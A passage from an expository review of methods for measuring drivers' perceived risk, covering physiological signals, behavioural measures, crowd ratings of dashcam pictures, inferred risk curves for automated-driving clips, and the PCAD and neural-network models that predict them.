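| Steering reversals per second | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 |

In the narrowest lane, the car had 10 centimetres to spare on each side, and at 130 km/h people spent a quarter of the time outside the cones. Their reported effort was more than five times as high as in the widest lane, but their skin conductance hardly changed.

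The skin conductance readings correlated at more than 0.8 between runs because some people consistently had higher readings than others. As with Charlton and colleagues' repeated ratings, this kind of reliability doesn't help to tell scenes apart. Individual readings had a standard deviation of more than 3 microsiemens, while the averages for the four lanes at 130 km/h differed by about 0.2 microsiemens.

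The experiment is weaker evidence about danger than about effort. Hitting a simulated cone could not injure participants, so they may have worked hard without feeling at risk. Melman and colleagues also attached the electrodes to participants' hands and wrists, where turning the wheel could have disturbed the signal.

### What bodily signals add

Bodily signals are appealing mainly because they don't depend on how someone interprets a question or uses a scale. Newcomb and Spurr (1984), in *Galvanic Skin Response As An Indicator Of Stress During Driving*, argue that drivers can't control the response, so their prejudices don't affect it, and that measuring it also reveals reactions too faint for them to notice. Such measurements could help with the dispute over Fuller's theory, in which drivers may be guided by a feeling of risk they can't report.

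However, sweating has many causes. A sudden obstacle may produce a skin response through surprise alone, and a demanding but safe manoeuvre may do so through effort. In a study of 60 people on a rural road, the types of event with the strongest skin responses also had the hardest braking, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The timing of the signals suggested that mental effort, rather than the physical work of driving, caused the responses, but it doesn't separate effort from fear.

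Heart rate has similar problems. It also has to be observed for longer than skin conductance, according to the literature review in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), so it is less suitable for brief moments of danger. In one of the studies reviewed, heart rate rose during risky events, but the researchers found no quantitative relation between heart rate and perceived risk. The 2025 study's own experiment used continuous comfort ratings as the reference, and facial emotion recognition failed to detect when people felt unsafe. Researchers looking for an alternative to ratings may therefore still need ratings to test it.

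*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) compared heart rates in a high-risk and a low-risk automated ride. For part of the ride, heart rates were higher in the high-risk condition, at 88 to 91 beats per minute against 84 to 86. They then gradually fell, while heart rates in the low-risk condition did not. The paper attributes the fall to people coming to trust the car because it made no mistakes. They may also have got used to the experiment. In Melman and colleagues' simulator, average heart rate fell from 81 beats per minute in the first run to 77 in the third, even though the order of the speeds varied between participants.

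### Inferring perceived risk from behaviour

Steering and braking have some of the same advantages as bodily signals, and they are easier to record. But the risk field shows why the same behaviour can mean different things. Behaviour is therefore not necessarily a more accurate measure of perceived risk than ratings, even though a driver loses time by braking and nothing by moving a slider.

Kolekar and colleagues used the same field and costs to fit their model to the volunteer's normal and fast laps. They changed only how the driver responded to risk, mainly by raising the threshold from 3,000 to 5,200 and the desired speed from 21.6 to 26 metres per second. According to their model, the volunteer would have perceived the same risk at a given position and speed, but accepted more of it when asked to drive faster. A researcher who saw only the faster driving could easily conclude that the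 road had seemed safer.

Steering can be just as misleading when the driver lacks room to swerve. If the grass verge in the worked example were a row of parked cars with a cost of 2,500, the total risk in the middle of the lane would rise from about 2,030 to 2,710. Moving 25 centimetres to the right would now increase it to about 3,670. The driver would therefore have no reason to swerve, despite perceiving more risk than the driver who swerves beside the verge. Slowing down would still reduce the risk, so a researcher would have to measure speed as well as steering.

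Drivers also steer for reasons unrelated to danger. On the test track, most drivers cut a corner by using the tarmac of a side road, probably out of habit or convenience. In Melman and colleagues' experiment, people driving at 130 km/h reversed the steering wheel nearly twice as often in the narrowest lane as in the widest. Steering reversals followed lane width much more closely than skin conductance did, but a narrow lane requires more corrections whether or not the driver is afraid.

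In *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, Jensen, Luster and colleagues allow for some of the variety in how drivers respond to the same level of risk by predicting a range of likely actions in each situation. This helps anticipate what a driver will do. Inferring the level of risk from a driver's action is harder, because the same action can follow from several levels of risk.

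Behavioural measures can also miss risk that people perceive. In the automated Nissan, drivers sometimes held their hands near the wheel without taking over. Researchers who recorded only takeovers would count those moments as calm.

The close match between drivers' verbal ratings and their steering in the obstacle experiment came from unusually controlled conditions. Speed was fixed, every obstacle was the same, and the road was 7 metres wide with no other traffic, so drivers could respond only by steering and had room to do so. Developers who derive risk labels from drivers' stops and swerves in everyday traffic have none of these controls.

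## A crowd of 1,378 people rating still pictures

The risk field came from experiments with eight drivers or fewer. De Winter and colleagues instead collected about 650 ratings for each of 210 dashcam pictures, enough to estimate how reliable one person's rating is and how many raters a study needs.

### Pictures, payment and exclusions

The pictures came from KITTI, a public collection of camera and sensor recordings made by a car driving around Karlsruhe, Germany. All were taken on one afternoon in September 2011 and show ordinary driving. A third show city streets, a third residential streets, and a third highways or rural roads. In *Human driver risk perception model*, a master's thesis on the same survey, Hoogmoed (2021) explains that choosing frames at random gave some near-duplicates, so frames were chosen at regular intervals instead. Even so, the 210 pictures come from only 26 drives,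 and all 70 highway and rural pictures come from six of those drives.

Participants signed up through Appen, an online platform that pays people for small tasks. Each rated 100 randomly chosen pictures on the slider from 0 to 10, typically taking about four seconds per picture. De Winter and colleagues report the results as percentages of the scale, so 33% means 3.3 out of 10.

Participants received 25 US cents for a survey that, according to the instructions, would take about 25 minutes. The researchers kept the pay low to avoid pressuring people in poorer countries to take part. Some people still tried to collect it more than once, and Hoogmoed describes participants who reused the code that proved they had finished.

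Of the 1,918 participants, the researchers excluded anyone who:

- said they had not read the instructions
- finished in less than five minutes
- hardly varied their ratings (a standard deviation below 5% of the scale)
- had ratings for fewer than 90 pictures, because of database errors
- had already taken part from the same internet address, in which case only the first attempt counted

These rules removed 540 people, mostly for repeated addresses, and left 1,378.

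The exclusions made little difference to the average ratings. Hoogmoed analysed the data before applying most of them and found the same correlation of 0.98 between two halves of the crowd. The average correlation between one person and everyone else was 0.38, compared with 0.41 after the exclusions. Someone who moves the slider at random pulls every picture's average towards the same value, which barely changes the order of the pictures when there are hundreds of other ratings. Two such people in a group of ten would distort the order much more.

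None of these rules compared a participant's ratings with other people's, so they did not create agreement by removing people who disagreed. Some checks do risk this. For example, He and colleagues also removed sequences of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern.

### How 0.98 and 0.41 can both be true

De Winter and colleagues got the 0.98 by correlating the average ratings of two groups of 689 people, and the 0.41 by comparing each person's 100 ratings with the whole crowd's averages.

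They do not give a single-rater reliability, but the Spearman–Brown formula, run backwards, provides a rough one. Each average in the split came from about 326 ratings, so

$$p = \frac{R_k}{k-(k-1)R_k} = \frac{0.98}{326-325\times 0.98} \approx 0.13$$

Because 0.98 is rounded, *p* could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.17. The table shows what this means for smaller groups rating the same pictures.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the mean | Range allowing for rounding | Expected correlation with a very large crowd |
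|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.11–0.17 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.19–0.29 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.95 |

So about 87% of the variation in one person's ratings comes from something other than the differences between pictures that people agree on.

The expected correlation for one rater, 0.36, is slightly below the observed 0.41. Rounding could explain the gap, since a *p* of 0.17 gives 0.41. Differences in leniency also add some noise to the averages, because each person saw only about half of the pictures, but they don't affect a correlation calculated within one person's ratings.

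If leniency counts fully as error, reliability is lower still. Hoogmoed reports that different people's ratings of the same picture had a standard deviation of about 26 points out of 100, while the pictures' averages had a standard deviation of only 8. That gives a reliability of 64/(64 + 676), or about 0.09. A developer who wants a fixed threshold, such as "slow down above 50%", should use a value close to this lower figure.

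Raters also varied widely around the 0.41 average. A quarter of the participants had ratings that correlated with the crowd's at less than 0.29, and another quarter at more than 0.57, a much wider spread than chance would produce with 100 pictures each. About one in 20 correlated negatively. Some of these people probably clicked carelessly, and a few may have read the scale backwards.

Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* that other raters may have interpreted the question differently. Hoogmoed suspects that some raters counted only hazards they could see, while others included hazards that might appear. The survey can't distinguish such differences from carelessness, because nobody rated the same picture twice.

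These reliabilities apply only to this crowd and these pictures. Groups of 8 to 14 raters, as in the earlier studies, would have had a reliability of about 0.55 to 0.68 here. If the pictures' average ratings were spread twice as widely and the error stayed the same, about 15 raters instead of 60 would be enough for a reliability of 0.90.

### Differences between countries

Average ratings differed considerably between countries. The 64 Ukrainian participants gave the pictures an average of 24%, the 68 Russians 27%, the 591 Venezuelans 33%, the 57 Indians 35% and the 95 Americans 38%.

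Even so, people from different countries put the pictures in a similar order. The American averages correlated at 0.82 with the combined Russian and Ukrainian averages. These groups were much smaller than the two halves of the crowd, with about 45 and 63 ratings per picture, so a perfect correlation was unlikely. When de Winter and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of the same sizes from the whole crowd, the average correlation was 0.86. Dividing 0.82 by 0.86 suggests that the correlation would be about 0.95 with very large groups. The small difference between the countries is probably real, because the random groups rarely produced a correlation as low as 0.82.

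Russians and Ukrainians rated most pictures lower than Americans did, but rated the riskiest ones similarly. Adding a fixed number of points to the Russian and Ukrainian ratings would therefore not make them match the American ones.

It is also doubtful that Americans generally see more danger than other people. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Driver Risk-Perception*, Sivak, Soler and colleagues (1989) showed 100 slides of American and Spanish traffic to 80 drivers in each of four countries: the United States, Spain, West Germany and Brazil. The Americans tended to give the lowest ratings and the Spanish the highest. The two studies used different pictures, scales, countries and recruitment methods. Sivak and colleagues warn that the differences they found between countries could come from how they recruited participants.

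The results for video are less clear than those for the German pictures. In *Risk perception*, Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues (2020) had 800 people watch 16 one-minute dashcam clips from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe, and press a key whenever they felt the situation was becoming risky. All groups generally pressed most often for the Indian roads and least often for the Western European ones, apart from a busy street in Amsterdam.

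At some moments, however, people's reactions depended on what they were used to. Indian participants pressed less often than Americans or Venezuelans when a stationary car appeared on an Indian highway. They pressed more often than Western Europeans when the driver overtook on the inside, which looks like normal overtaking to people used to driving on the right. Venezuelans were better than others at spotting inconspicuous roadworks on a Venezuelan street.

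Bazilinskyy and colleagues conclude that familiarity can make people less sensitive to a hazard or better at recognising it. If so, adjusting for how lenient a country's raters are overall isn't enough to correct their ratings, because the same raters may be more sensitive to one hazard and less to another. This effect would have been hard to detect with the German pictures, since few of them would have contained hazards specific to Venezuela or India.

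Some of the individual differences may be due to chance. Comparing ten pairs of groups over 12 five-second intervals in each of 16 clips gives 1,920 comparisons, and at the researchers' significance level of 0.005, up to about ten of them could be significant by chance. The groups were also small, with 52 Indians and 32 Western Europeans. A key press depends on how willing someone is to press as well as on whether they noticed anything. The Americans pressed most often overall, but they were also older than the other groups and mostly women, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that they may have taken the task more seriously.

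### Driving experience

How often people drove had almost no effect on how they ordered the German pictures. Average ratings from people who drove less than once a month correlated at 0.96 with those from people who drove more. This is close to the highest correlation that could be expected, since two random groups of those sizes would correlate at about 0.97 given the single-rater reliability of 0.13. A person's average rating was also almost unrelated to age, gender or annual mileage.

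Benda and Hoyos (1983) had found that experience did matter. In their sorting task, as Charlton and colleagues describe it, experienced drivers ranked 39 traffic situations by danger, while drivers with roughly half as many years of experience grouped them by type of hazard and did not distinguish levels of danger. The pattern was the same with film clips. *Age and skill differences in classifying hazardous traffic scenes* starts from a related hypothesis, that young, inexperienced drivers classify scenes by the hazards actually present, while more experienced drivers also consider potential hazards.

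These results may not conflict. With a slider, everyone has to give a degree of danger, including people who would otherwise have sorted the scenes differently. Driving frequency is also a poor measure of experience, because someone who rarely drives now may have held a licence for 30 years. The survey recorded when people got their first licence, and *Supplementary data for the paper 'Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes'* (2023) makes the raw data public, so researchers could check whether years of experience matter more.

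In the slide study, Sivak and colleagues found that bus, taxi and truck drivers aged 35 to 45 gave the features of a scene about the same weights as other drivers of that age. Younger drivers tended to give lower ratings overall than middle-aged and older ones.

### Predicting the crowd's average

De Winter and colleagues wanted to know whether a car could predict these ratings from its own sensors. They used YOLOv4, a program that finds objects in pictures and draws a box around each one, to measure the number of people in view and the average size of the boxes around people and vehicles. The boxes are larger when the people and vehicles are closer. They also used the car's speed, which KITTI records but the raters never saw.

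The number of people correlated with the average ratings at 0.33, box size at 0.54 and speed at −0.63. A regression with the two visual features had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, and adding speed raised this to 0.75. (The discussion section of the same paper gives 0.59 and 0.74.) The full equation, with rounded coefficients, is

$$\text{rating (\%)} = 34.9 + 2.3 \times \text{people} + 0.05 \times \text{box size} - 0.70 \times \text{speed}$$

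Box size is the average square root of the boxes' areas, in pixels, and speed is in metres per second. The predicted rating is about 17% for an empty road at 25 metres per second, and about 41% for a street at 5 metres per second with two people in view and an average box size of 100 pixels.

The full equation matched the crowd's averages better than 98.6% of individual participants did. De Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that computer vision could outperform human raters, but the comparison favours the equation because they fitted it to the crowd's averages for the same pictures, while participants gave only their own opinions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about nine raters would match the crowd as well as the full equation does, and the average of about four would match it as well as the equation without speed does.

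The equation also leaves 44% of the variation in the average ratings unexplained. Each picture has about 650 ratings, so almost none of that is noise, and a better model could in principle predict most of it.

It is less clear how well the equation would work elsewhere. It has only three predictors, so it can't have adapted closely to individual pictures. But pictures from the same drive look alike, and the researchers did not test the equation on new drives. They suspect that the number of people would be a worse predictor in cities with crowded pavements. In KITTI, some of the people are walking in streets they share with cars.

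Results from Sivak and colleagues support this doubt. They coded their slides for 23 features and estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. Pedestrians or cyclists in view slightly lowered the ratings, while an urban setting and uncertainty about what might happen raised them. Ratings of the German pictures may therefore have been higher when people were in view partly because people tend to appear in busy, unpredictable places.

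Features chosen from theory did worse at first. Hoogmoed built a model from earlier research and crash statistics, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at only 0.28. One reason was that the model scored highways and rural roads as the most dangerous, because they have more deaths per kilometre of road in the Netherlands, while the raters gave higher ratings to city and residential streets. Adjusting the weights to fit the ratings raised the correlation to between 0.54 and 0.57.

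### Why faster scenes looked safer

It seems odd that pictures taken at higher speeds received lower ratings, when people who watch one road at increasing speeds rate it as more dangerous. Both can be true because drivers choose different speeds on different roads. An invented example shows how:

| Road | Speed (km/h) | Rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping street | 20 | 4 |
| Shopping street | 30 | 5 |
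| Shopping street | 40 | 6 |
| Motorway | 100 | 1 |
| Motorway | 110 | 2 |
| Motorway | 120 | 3 |

On each road, the rating rises by one point for every 10 km/h. Across all six rows, speed and rating correlate at −0.76.

De Winter and colleagues connect this with "self-explaining roads", whose design leads drivers to choose a suitable speed. A straight, empty road looks safe and allows fast driving, unlike a narrow street full of people. Driessen and colleagues describe the same pattern as risk compensation, in which drivers slow down in more demanding surroundings. Hoogmoed found that the link between speed and ratings was strongest within the highway and rural pictures and weakest within the city pictures, so differences between highways and city streets don't fully explain the pattern.

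Speed is an imperfect guide to the danger drivers perceive. In *Risk, Speed, and Countermeasures on Rural New Zealand Roads* (Charlton and Starkey, 2015), 75 people controlled the speed of road videos with the pedals of a driving simulator and rated the risk during a second viewing. They generally drove slower where they rated the risk higher. But they also slowed down for speed limits and drove faster in wide lanes without perceiving any difference in risk.

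Using still pictures may have exaggerated the reversal. The picture rated riskiest shows a car approaching from the front, but the car with the camera was almost stationary. De Winter and colleagues think people would have rated the scene less risky if they had seen this on video. However, they cite video studies with correlations of −0.45 to −0.63 between speed and perceived risk, so the lack of speed information in still pictures can't explain the whole pattern.

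The direction of speed's effect on the ratings can change when researchers account for more of the scene. Sivak and colleagues told participants how fast they were supposedly travelling in the American slides, but for the Spanish slides the researchers had to guess the traffic's speed from the scene. Higher speed slightly raised the ratings when the other 22 features were held constant, mostly among the Spanish drivers.

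The distinction matters if a car uses such an equation to choose its speed. The equation fitted to the German pictures predicts that accelerating from 10 to 20 metres per second on the same street, with the same people in view, lowers perceived risk by 7 percentage points. It may predict the difference in perceived risk between two roads quite well, but using it to choose a speed on either road would give the wrong answer.

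### What still pictures hide

Raters of a still picture have to guess what everyone in it is about to do. The picture rated third most dangerous shows a garbage truck, and Hoogmoed notes that it is hard to tell whether the camera car is already turning left or waiting for the truck. Ratings are lower for later pictures, in which the truck has gone further round the corner. The high rating may partly reflect this uncertainty, which a second or two of video might have resolved.

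Still pictures can also make a real danger look harmless. The stationary car on the highway caused a burst of key presses in the clips that Bazilinskyy and colleagues used, but in a photograph it could look like any other car in traffic.

In other cases the raters probably saw something that the computer did not detect. The equation's largest underestimate was for a picture of a railway crossing, where the crowd's average rating was 50% and the prediction was 30%. Other road users were far away, and YOLOv4 was not used to detect railway tracks. Such cases are one reason Driessen and colleagues later tested GPT-4V, a vision-language model, on the same pictures. But the crowd may also have overestimated the danger, because the driver had presumably checked that it was safe to cross, which the narrow picture did not show.

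Even video can leave out important information if it stops too early. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) compared ratings of clips that ended 0.4 seconds before a minor accident with ratings of the full clips. The average rating rose from 4.01 to 4.61 when people saw the accident. Hindsight could explain part of that rise, because a situation tends to seem more dangerous once people know it ended badly.

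## 2,164 people rating motorway clips for automated driving

Researchers can't tell from one score for a whole video clip when the danger came or how long it lasted. He and colleagues tried to recover this information for people watching an automated car in motorway traffic. They collected one score for every six seconds of video, then used a mathematical model to turn the scores into continuous curves, so much of the curves' shape came from the model rather than the raters.

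### 105 simulated events

The researchers simulated four types of event from the viewpoint of an automated car.

| Event type | What happens | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | The car ahead brakes to 60 km/h | 27 |
| Merging and braking | Another car joins the motorway in front of the automated car, then brakes hard | 27 |
| Lane change | Another car moves into the automated car's lane slowly, quickly or with a pause halfway, or turns back | 24 |
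| Automated car merging | The automated car joins dense traffic and has to brake | 27 |

In all types except the lane changes, the clips combined three initial gaps (5, 15 and 25 metres), three cruising speeds (80, 100 and 120 km/h) and three braking strengths (2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared). Some combinations are extreme, since a car at 120 km/h covers 5 metres in 0.15 seconds.

Each event lasted 30 seconds, or 36 for a lane change, and people watched it in order as five or six separate clips. After each clip they rated the risk on a slider from 0 to 10. The instructions were to rate the most dangerous moment, but the question was "How risky do you perceive the clip above?", so some people may have judged the clip as a whole.

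He and colleagues recruited 2,341 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, in the summer of 2023. They excluded 177 who did not finish or took less than 504 seconds, the playing time of the 84 clips each person had to watch. The remaining 2,164 all had a driving licence and were 31 years old on average. Nearly two-thirds lived in Portugal, Poland or Italy.

### Screening out people who disagreed

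The researchers then compared each person's ratings of an event with the group's average ratings of the same clips. If the correlation was below 0.3, they dropped that person's ratings for that event. With 84 ratings each, 2,164 people would have given 181,776 ratings. The final dataset has 141,628, which suggests that this rule removed about 22%.

The rule catches many careless raters, although roughly three in ten random sequences of five ratings would pass. It also removes people who sincerely disagreed with the group. For example, someone might be frightened while the car follows 5 metres behind another at a steady speed, and relieved when it brakes. The researchers would discard that person's ratings because they fell when the group's rose.

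The table shows how many ratings were left for each type of event, with a rough estimate of one rater's reliability.

| Event type | Ratings kept | One rater's reliability after screening |
|---|---|---|
| Merging and braking | 84% | 0.61 |
| Hard braking | 77% | 0.56 |
| Automated car merging | 76% | 0.50 |
| Lane change | 75% | 0.32 |

The reliabilities are calculated from the share of variation that He and colleagues attribute to a clip's position within its event and to the features they varied, after excluding differences in raters' leniency. The screening probably makes them too high, but they also leave out combined effects, such as strong braking mattering only in clips where a car brakes. Including these effects would raise the reliabilities.

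Even the lowest figure is well above the 0.13 for the German photographs. Screening explains some of the difference, but the clips also vary more than the photographs, from quiet driving to an emergency. With about 250 raters per event, a single-rater reliability of 0.32 gives the mean rating a reliability of 0.99.

Distance affected the ratings far more than braking did. In the hard-braking events, the initial gap explained 32% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, while the strength of braking explained less than 1%. The comparison somewhat favours distance, because viewers could see the gap in every clip, while the car ahead braked for only a few seconds.

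### What one number per clip leaves out

People tend to judge a past experience more by its most striking moments than by its length, which psychologists call duration neglect. The online ratings can't show whether viewers would neglect duration unprompted, because the instructions told them to.

The loss could still matter to a passenger. He and colleagues describe two clips in which perceived risk peaked at about 5.4 and 5.1, so their ratings would be similar. Averaged over the six seconds, however, perceived risk was 5.41 in one clip, which stayed near its peak throughout, and 2.78 in the other, which had a short spike. A developer who wanted to reduce the peak would treat the clips alike, though a passenger might find six seconds of steady danger much worse.

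The averages of 5.41 and 2.78 come from the curves that the researchers inferred, though, and are not themselves ratings. The example shows what a single score could leave out, but how much it leaves out depends on whether the curves are right.

### From five ratings to a curve

The inference works in five steps:

1. The script of each event gives the times at which something happens, such as another car approaching, changing lanes or braking.
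2. At each of these times the researchers place a bump, which rises fairly quickly and falls more slowly.
3. They combine the bumps with a baseline. In the hard-braking events they add them together. In the other types they use roughly the highest bump at each moment, so that two overlapping bumps don't produce an unrealistically high peak.
4. A computer adjusts the heights of the bumps until the highest point of the curve within each clip is close to the rating for that clip. It also penalises implausible shapes, such as sudden dips.
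5. The researchers rescale the curves to make different types of event comparable.

For the hard-braking events, the curve is

$$r(t) = b(t) + \sum_i w_i\,k_i(t-\tau_i), \qquad \max_{t \,\in\, \text{clip } j} r(t) \approx y_j$$

where $b$ is the baseline, $\tau_i$ is the time of a scripted action, $k_i$ is the shape of the bump that follows it, $w_i$ is its height and $y_j$ is the rating of clip $j$. Each bump is built from curves of the form $t^{\alpha-1}e^{-t/\beta}$. With invented values of $\alpha$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 1 second, the bump peaks after 2 seconds. It passes half its height 1.2 seconds before the peak and again 2.2 seconds after it.

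The online ratings fix only part of this.

| Part of the curve | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Highest point in each clip | Online ratings |
| When risk starts to rise | Script of the event |
| How fast it rises and falls | Continuous ratings from 25 people in a simulator |
| How overlapping bumps combine | Researchers' choice |
| Scale of one event type against another | A separate question about each type |

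A 30-second curve has about 300 points, one every tenth of a second, but a viewer supplied only five ratings. If somebody rates the third clip 7, a curve that stays at 7 for the whole clip fits that rating perfectly, and so does one that reaches 7 for only half a second. The choice between them depends on the assumed bumps. He and colleagues describe the result as 236 hours of perceived risk over time, but that figure is just 141,628 ratings multiplied by six seconds.

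The assumptions also affect comparisons between event types. The researchers found that risk was typically more concentrated in time when the automated car merged than when another car changed lanes. But they used different scripted times and combinations of bumps for these events, so some of the difference could come from the method.

An earlier version of the same paper placed each rating at the moment when the danger seemed greatest and drew a smooth line through the points. It called the resulting curves ground truth, although the later method gives different curves for the same ratings. He, Li and colleagues (2025) have published their code, the ratings and the cars' movements in *Data and code underlying the online perceived risk study*, so other researchers can try different assumptions.

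Rescaling also changes the scores. Participants said how dangerous each type of event was in general, and the researchers turned their answers into a scaling factor for each type. They then used that factor to stretch or squeeze each curve around its own median. For example, with a made-up factor of 0.8 and a median of 2, a peak of 7 becomes 6 and a low of 1 becomes 1.2. Rescaling may count some differences between event types twice, because participants had already rated clips of all four types on the same scale.

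### Checking the curves in a simulator

The continuous ratings came from an earlier study in which 25 people monitored an automated car in a driving simulator and pressed a sensor harder when they felt more at risk. He and colleagues used some of the simulated events to set the shapes of the bumps and kept nine, all merging-and-braking events, for testing.

For each test event, they cut the group's average 18-second trace into three parts and kept only the highest value in each, plus the first and last values of the whole trace. They then tried to reconstruct the rest from these values. The reconstructed traces had an average error of 0.29 on the 0-to-10 scale and an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the recorded ones.

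An error as small as 0.29 is weak evidence that the two curves match when the recorded ratings barely vary. In one such event, the error was only 0.27 even though the curves were not significantly correlated. The test was also easier than the online task because it provided the true first and last values, which the online task did not. It covered only one of the four event types, so the shapes assumed for the others, such as lane changes, remain untested.

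A more serious problem is that the recordings may not reflect perceived risk. In their 2023 paper on a model called PCAD, He and colleagues used the same simulator study and reported that people had pressed the sensor "following a fixed pattern regardless of the actual real-time risk level". They thought the timing reflected the instructions more than the danger, and chose not to test their model against it. The later paper uses these recordings both to shape its bumps and to test its model. If people did press in a fixed pattern, the bumps may describe how people press a sensor, and curves made from them would match other recordings of the same habit. Averaging over 25 people would not remove a pattern they shared.

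The test also uses the highest point of a continuous trace as the clip rating, whereas people make real clip ratings after watching the clip. The simulator participants also gave a spoken score after each event, and the 2023 paper compared four models with both measures. Every model fitted the spoken scores better than the peaks of the continuous ratings. PCAD, for instance, had an error of 2.25 for the spoken scores and 3.41 for the peaks. The two measures therefore don't seem interchangeable, though the spoken scores covered whole events, and people may find it easier to pick out the peak of a six-second clip.

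Bodily signals from the simulator gave mixed support. Across the nine test events, the highest inferred risk had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the largest pupil response and −0.35 with the largest heart-rate response. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

The timing of the pupil response matched better. The researchers shifted the pupil trace by up to 3 seconds to find its best match with the inferred curve. The median correlation was then 0.79, with the pupil leading by 0.4 seconds. But smooth traces that rise and fall once can match well by accident, and the match was better than chance in only four of the nine events.

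He and colleagues also conclude that heart rate follows perceived risk by about 2.5 seconds. Their results for single events don't support this very well. Heart rate matched the curve better than chance in three events, and in those it either coincided with the curve or came 1.1 seconds before it. In three of the others, the best match was at the 3-second limit of the search, which suggests there was no clear match.

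### How PCAD calculates perceived risk

PCAD, short for potential collision avoidance difficulty, builds on Fuller's theory that a feeling of risk reflects the difficulty of the driving task. The model measures difficulty as the smallest change in velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take the car off a collision course:

$$\text{perceived risk} = \lVert v_{\text{safe}} - v \rVert \times \left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{v_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

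Here $v$ is the car's velocity, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the nearest velocity that avoids the collision, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference speed such as the speed limit. The second factor gives the same manoeuvre more weight at high speed, when a crash would do more harm.

A car that is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second must lose the full 10 metres per second to avoid a collision by braking alone. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and in line, it could instead move 1.8 metres sideways in the 4 seconds available, which takes a sideways speed of 0.45 metres per second. PCAD uses the smaller number. At a gap of 20 metres, the required sideways speed doubles to 0.9 metres per second. For two cars in line, the basic difficulty is therefore close to the car's width divided by the time to collision.

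If the gap isn't closing, the basic difficulty is zero, even at 5 metres. People do feel at risk at that distance, so PCAD adjusts both cars' velocities for acceleration and for uncertainty, such as the chance that the car ahead will suddenly brake. PCAD explained 90% of the variation in the average spoken ratings of 18 simulator events with the uncertainty adjustment, compared with 58% without it.

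PCAD predicted individual ratings less well, with an error of 2.25 points even after the researchers stretched each person's ratings to fill the 0–10 scale.

### Predicting the curves from the cars' movements

To test whether traffic measurements could predict the inferred curves, He and colleagues trained a neural network on gaps, speeds, accelerations and similar measurements, together with their averages over the previous 5 seconds. They tested it on events that were not in its training data. They also adjusted the settings of PCAD and the Driver's Risk Field, which adds up how bad it would be for the car to be in each place the driver believes it could reach, and tested both models on the same events.

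The first column of numbers below gives each model's average error on the 0-to-10 scale. The other columns give the model's correlation with the curve within each event, averaged over events.

| Model | Error | Hard braking | Merging and braking | Lane change | Automated car merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| PCAD | 1.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
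| Driver's Risk Field | 2.12 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The neural network did best on every measure. Of the other two, PCAD had smaller errors, but the Driver's Risk Field followed the rise and fall of the curves better in three of the four types.

The errors are probably large because the inferred curves seldom come near zero. They were above 3 for two-thirds of the time in lane changes, and above about 1.9 in the other types. Neither physics-based model can add a constant to its output, so if it gives a value near zero during calm driving, it will be about 2 points too low. The neural network can learn this baseline easily. Letting the other two models add a constant would be a fairer test of how well they represent perceived danger.

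The test events also closely resembled the training events. A hard-braking event with a 15-metre gap at 100 km/h could be in the test set while the same event at 80 or 120 km/h was in the training set. He and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which they trained the network on three event types and tested it on the fourth. They grouped moments by inferred risk and compared the average prediction at each level with the average of the curve. The predictions were off by 0.45 to 0.97 points, depending on which type was left out. Adding ten events of the missing type to the training data reduced the error to between 0.09 and 0.35 points, so the network seems to need at least a few examples of each kind of situation.

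The researchers examined which measurements the network relied on. While inferred risk was rising, signs of conflict such as closing speed and braking had more influence than in stable periods. While it was falling, speed and the size of the gap regained influence. The researchers interpret this as a change in how people use the cues, but it could also follow partly from the assumed shape of the bumps. If the curve has to fall slowly after the braking ends, the network has to predict the remaining risk from something other than braking.

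The network was trained to predict the average opinion of people watching simulated traffic, including any mistakes they shared. Its errors therefore don't measure how well it predicts crashes, and the simulated events have no crash records to compare its predictions with.

An error of 0.51 does not show that the network can predict how a given passenger feels. It never predicted one person's ratings, and the screening had already removed many of the people who differed most from the group. The viewers also watched the clips on a screen, and it is unclear whether sitting in a real car would raise all ratings equally or change which events seem worst.

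### Continuous ratings on a race track

Recording ratings while the video plays, as the New Zealand study did with a thumbwheel, removes the need to infer the curve. Ju and Wallraven (2023), in *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, used a joystick for this. They showed 78 students in Seoul seven two-minute videos of different people driving the Nürburgring, a German race track. The students rated risk continuously during one showing and speed during another. At the end of each round, they also chose the most and least risky videos, or the fastest and slowest.

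In all seven videos, the average risk rating peaked on a bend while the gap to the car ahead was shrinking. The lowest ratings came mostly on straights. These results are plausible, and they show when the danger seemed greatest without any assumption about the shape of the rating curve.

Joystick ratings lag behind the video because people need time to notice a change and move their hand. This delay may explain one of the study's main findings. Ju and Wallraven looked for the moment in each video when the students most underestimated or overestimated the car's speed. All seven of the largest underestimates came while the car was speeding up, and all seven of the largest overestimates while it was slowing down. They attribute the errors to bends, straights and the distance to other cars. But a rating that is always a second or two late would also be too low during acceleration and too high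 during braking, even if the students judged speed perfectly. Risk ratings would have the same delay, which matters when the danger lasts only a few seconds.

Ju and Wallraven also compared the continuous ratings with participants' overall choices of the safest and most dangerous videos. Videos with a higher average risk rating were chosen less often as the safest, with a rank correlation of −0.83. For choices of the most dangerous video, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.70, which is not statistically significant with only seven videos.

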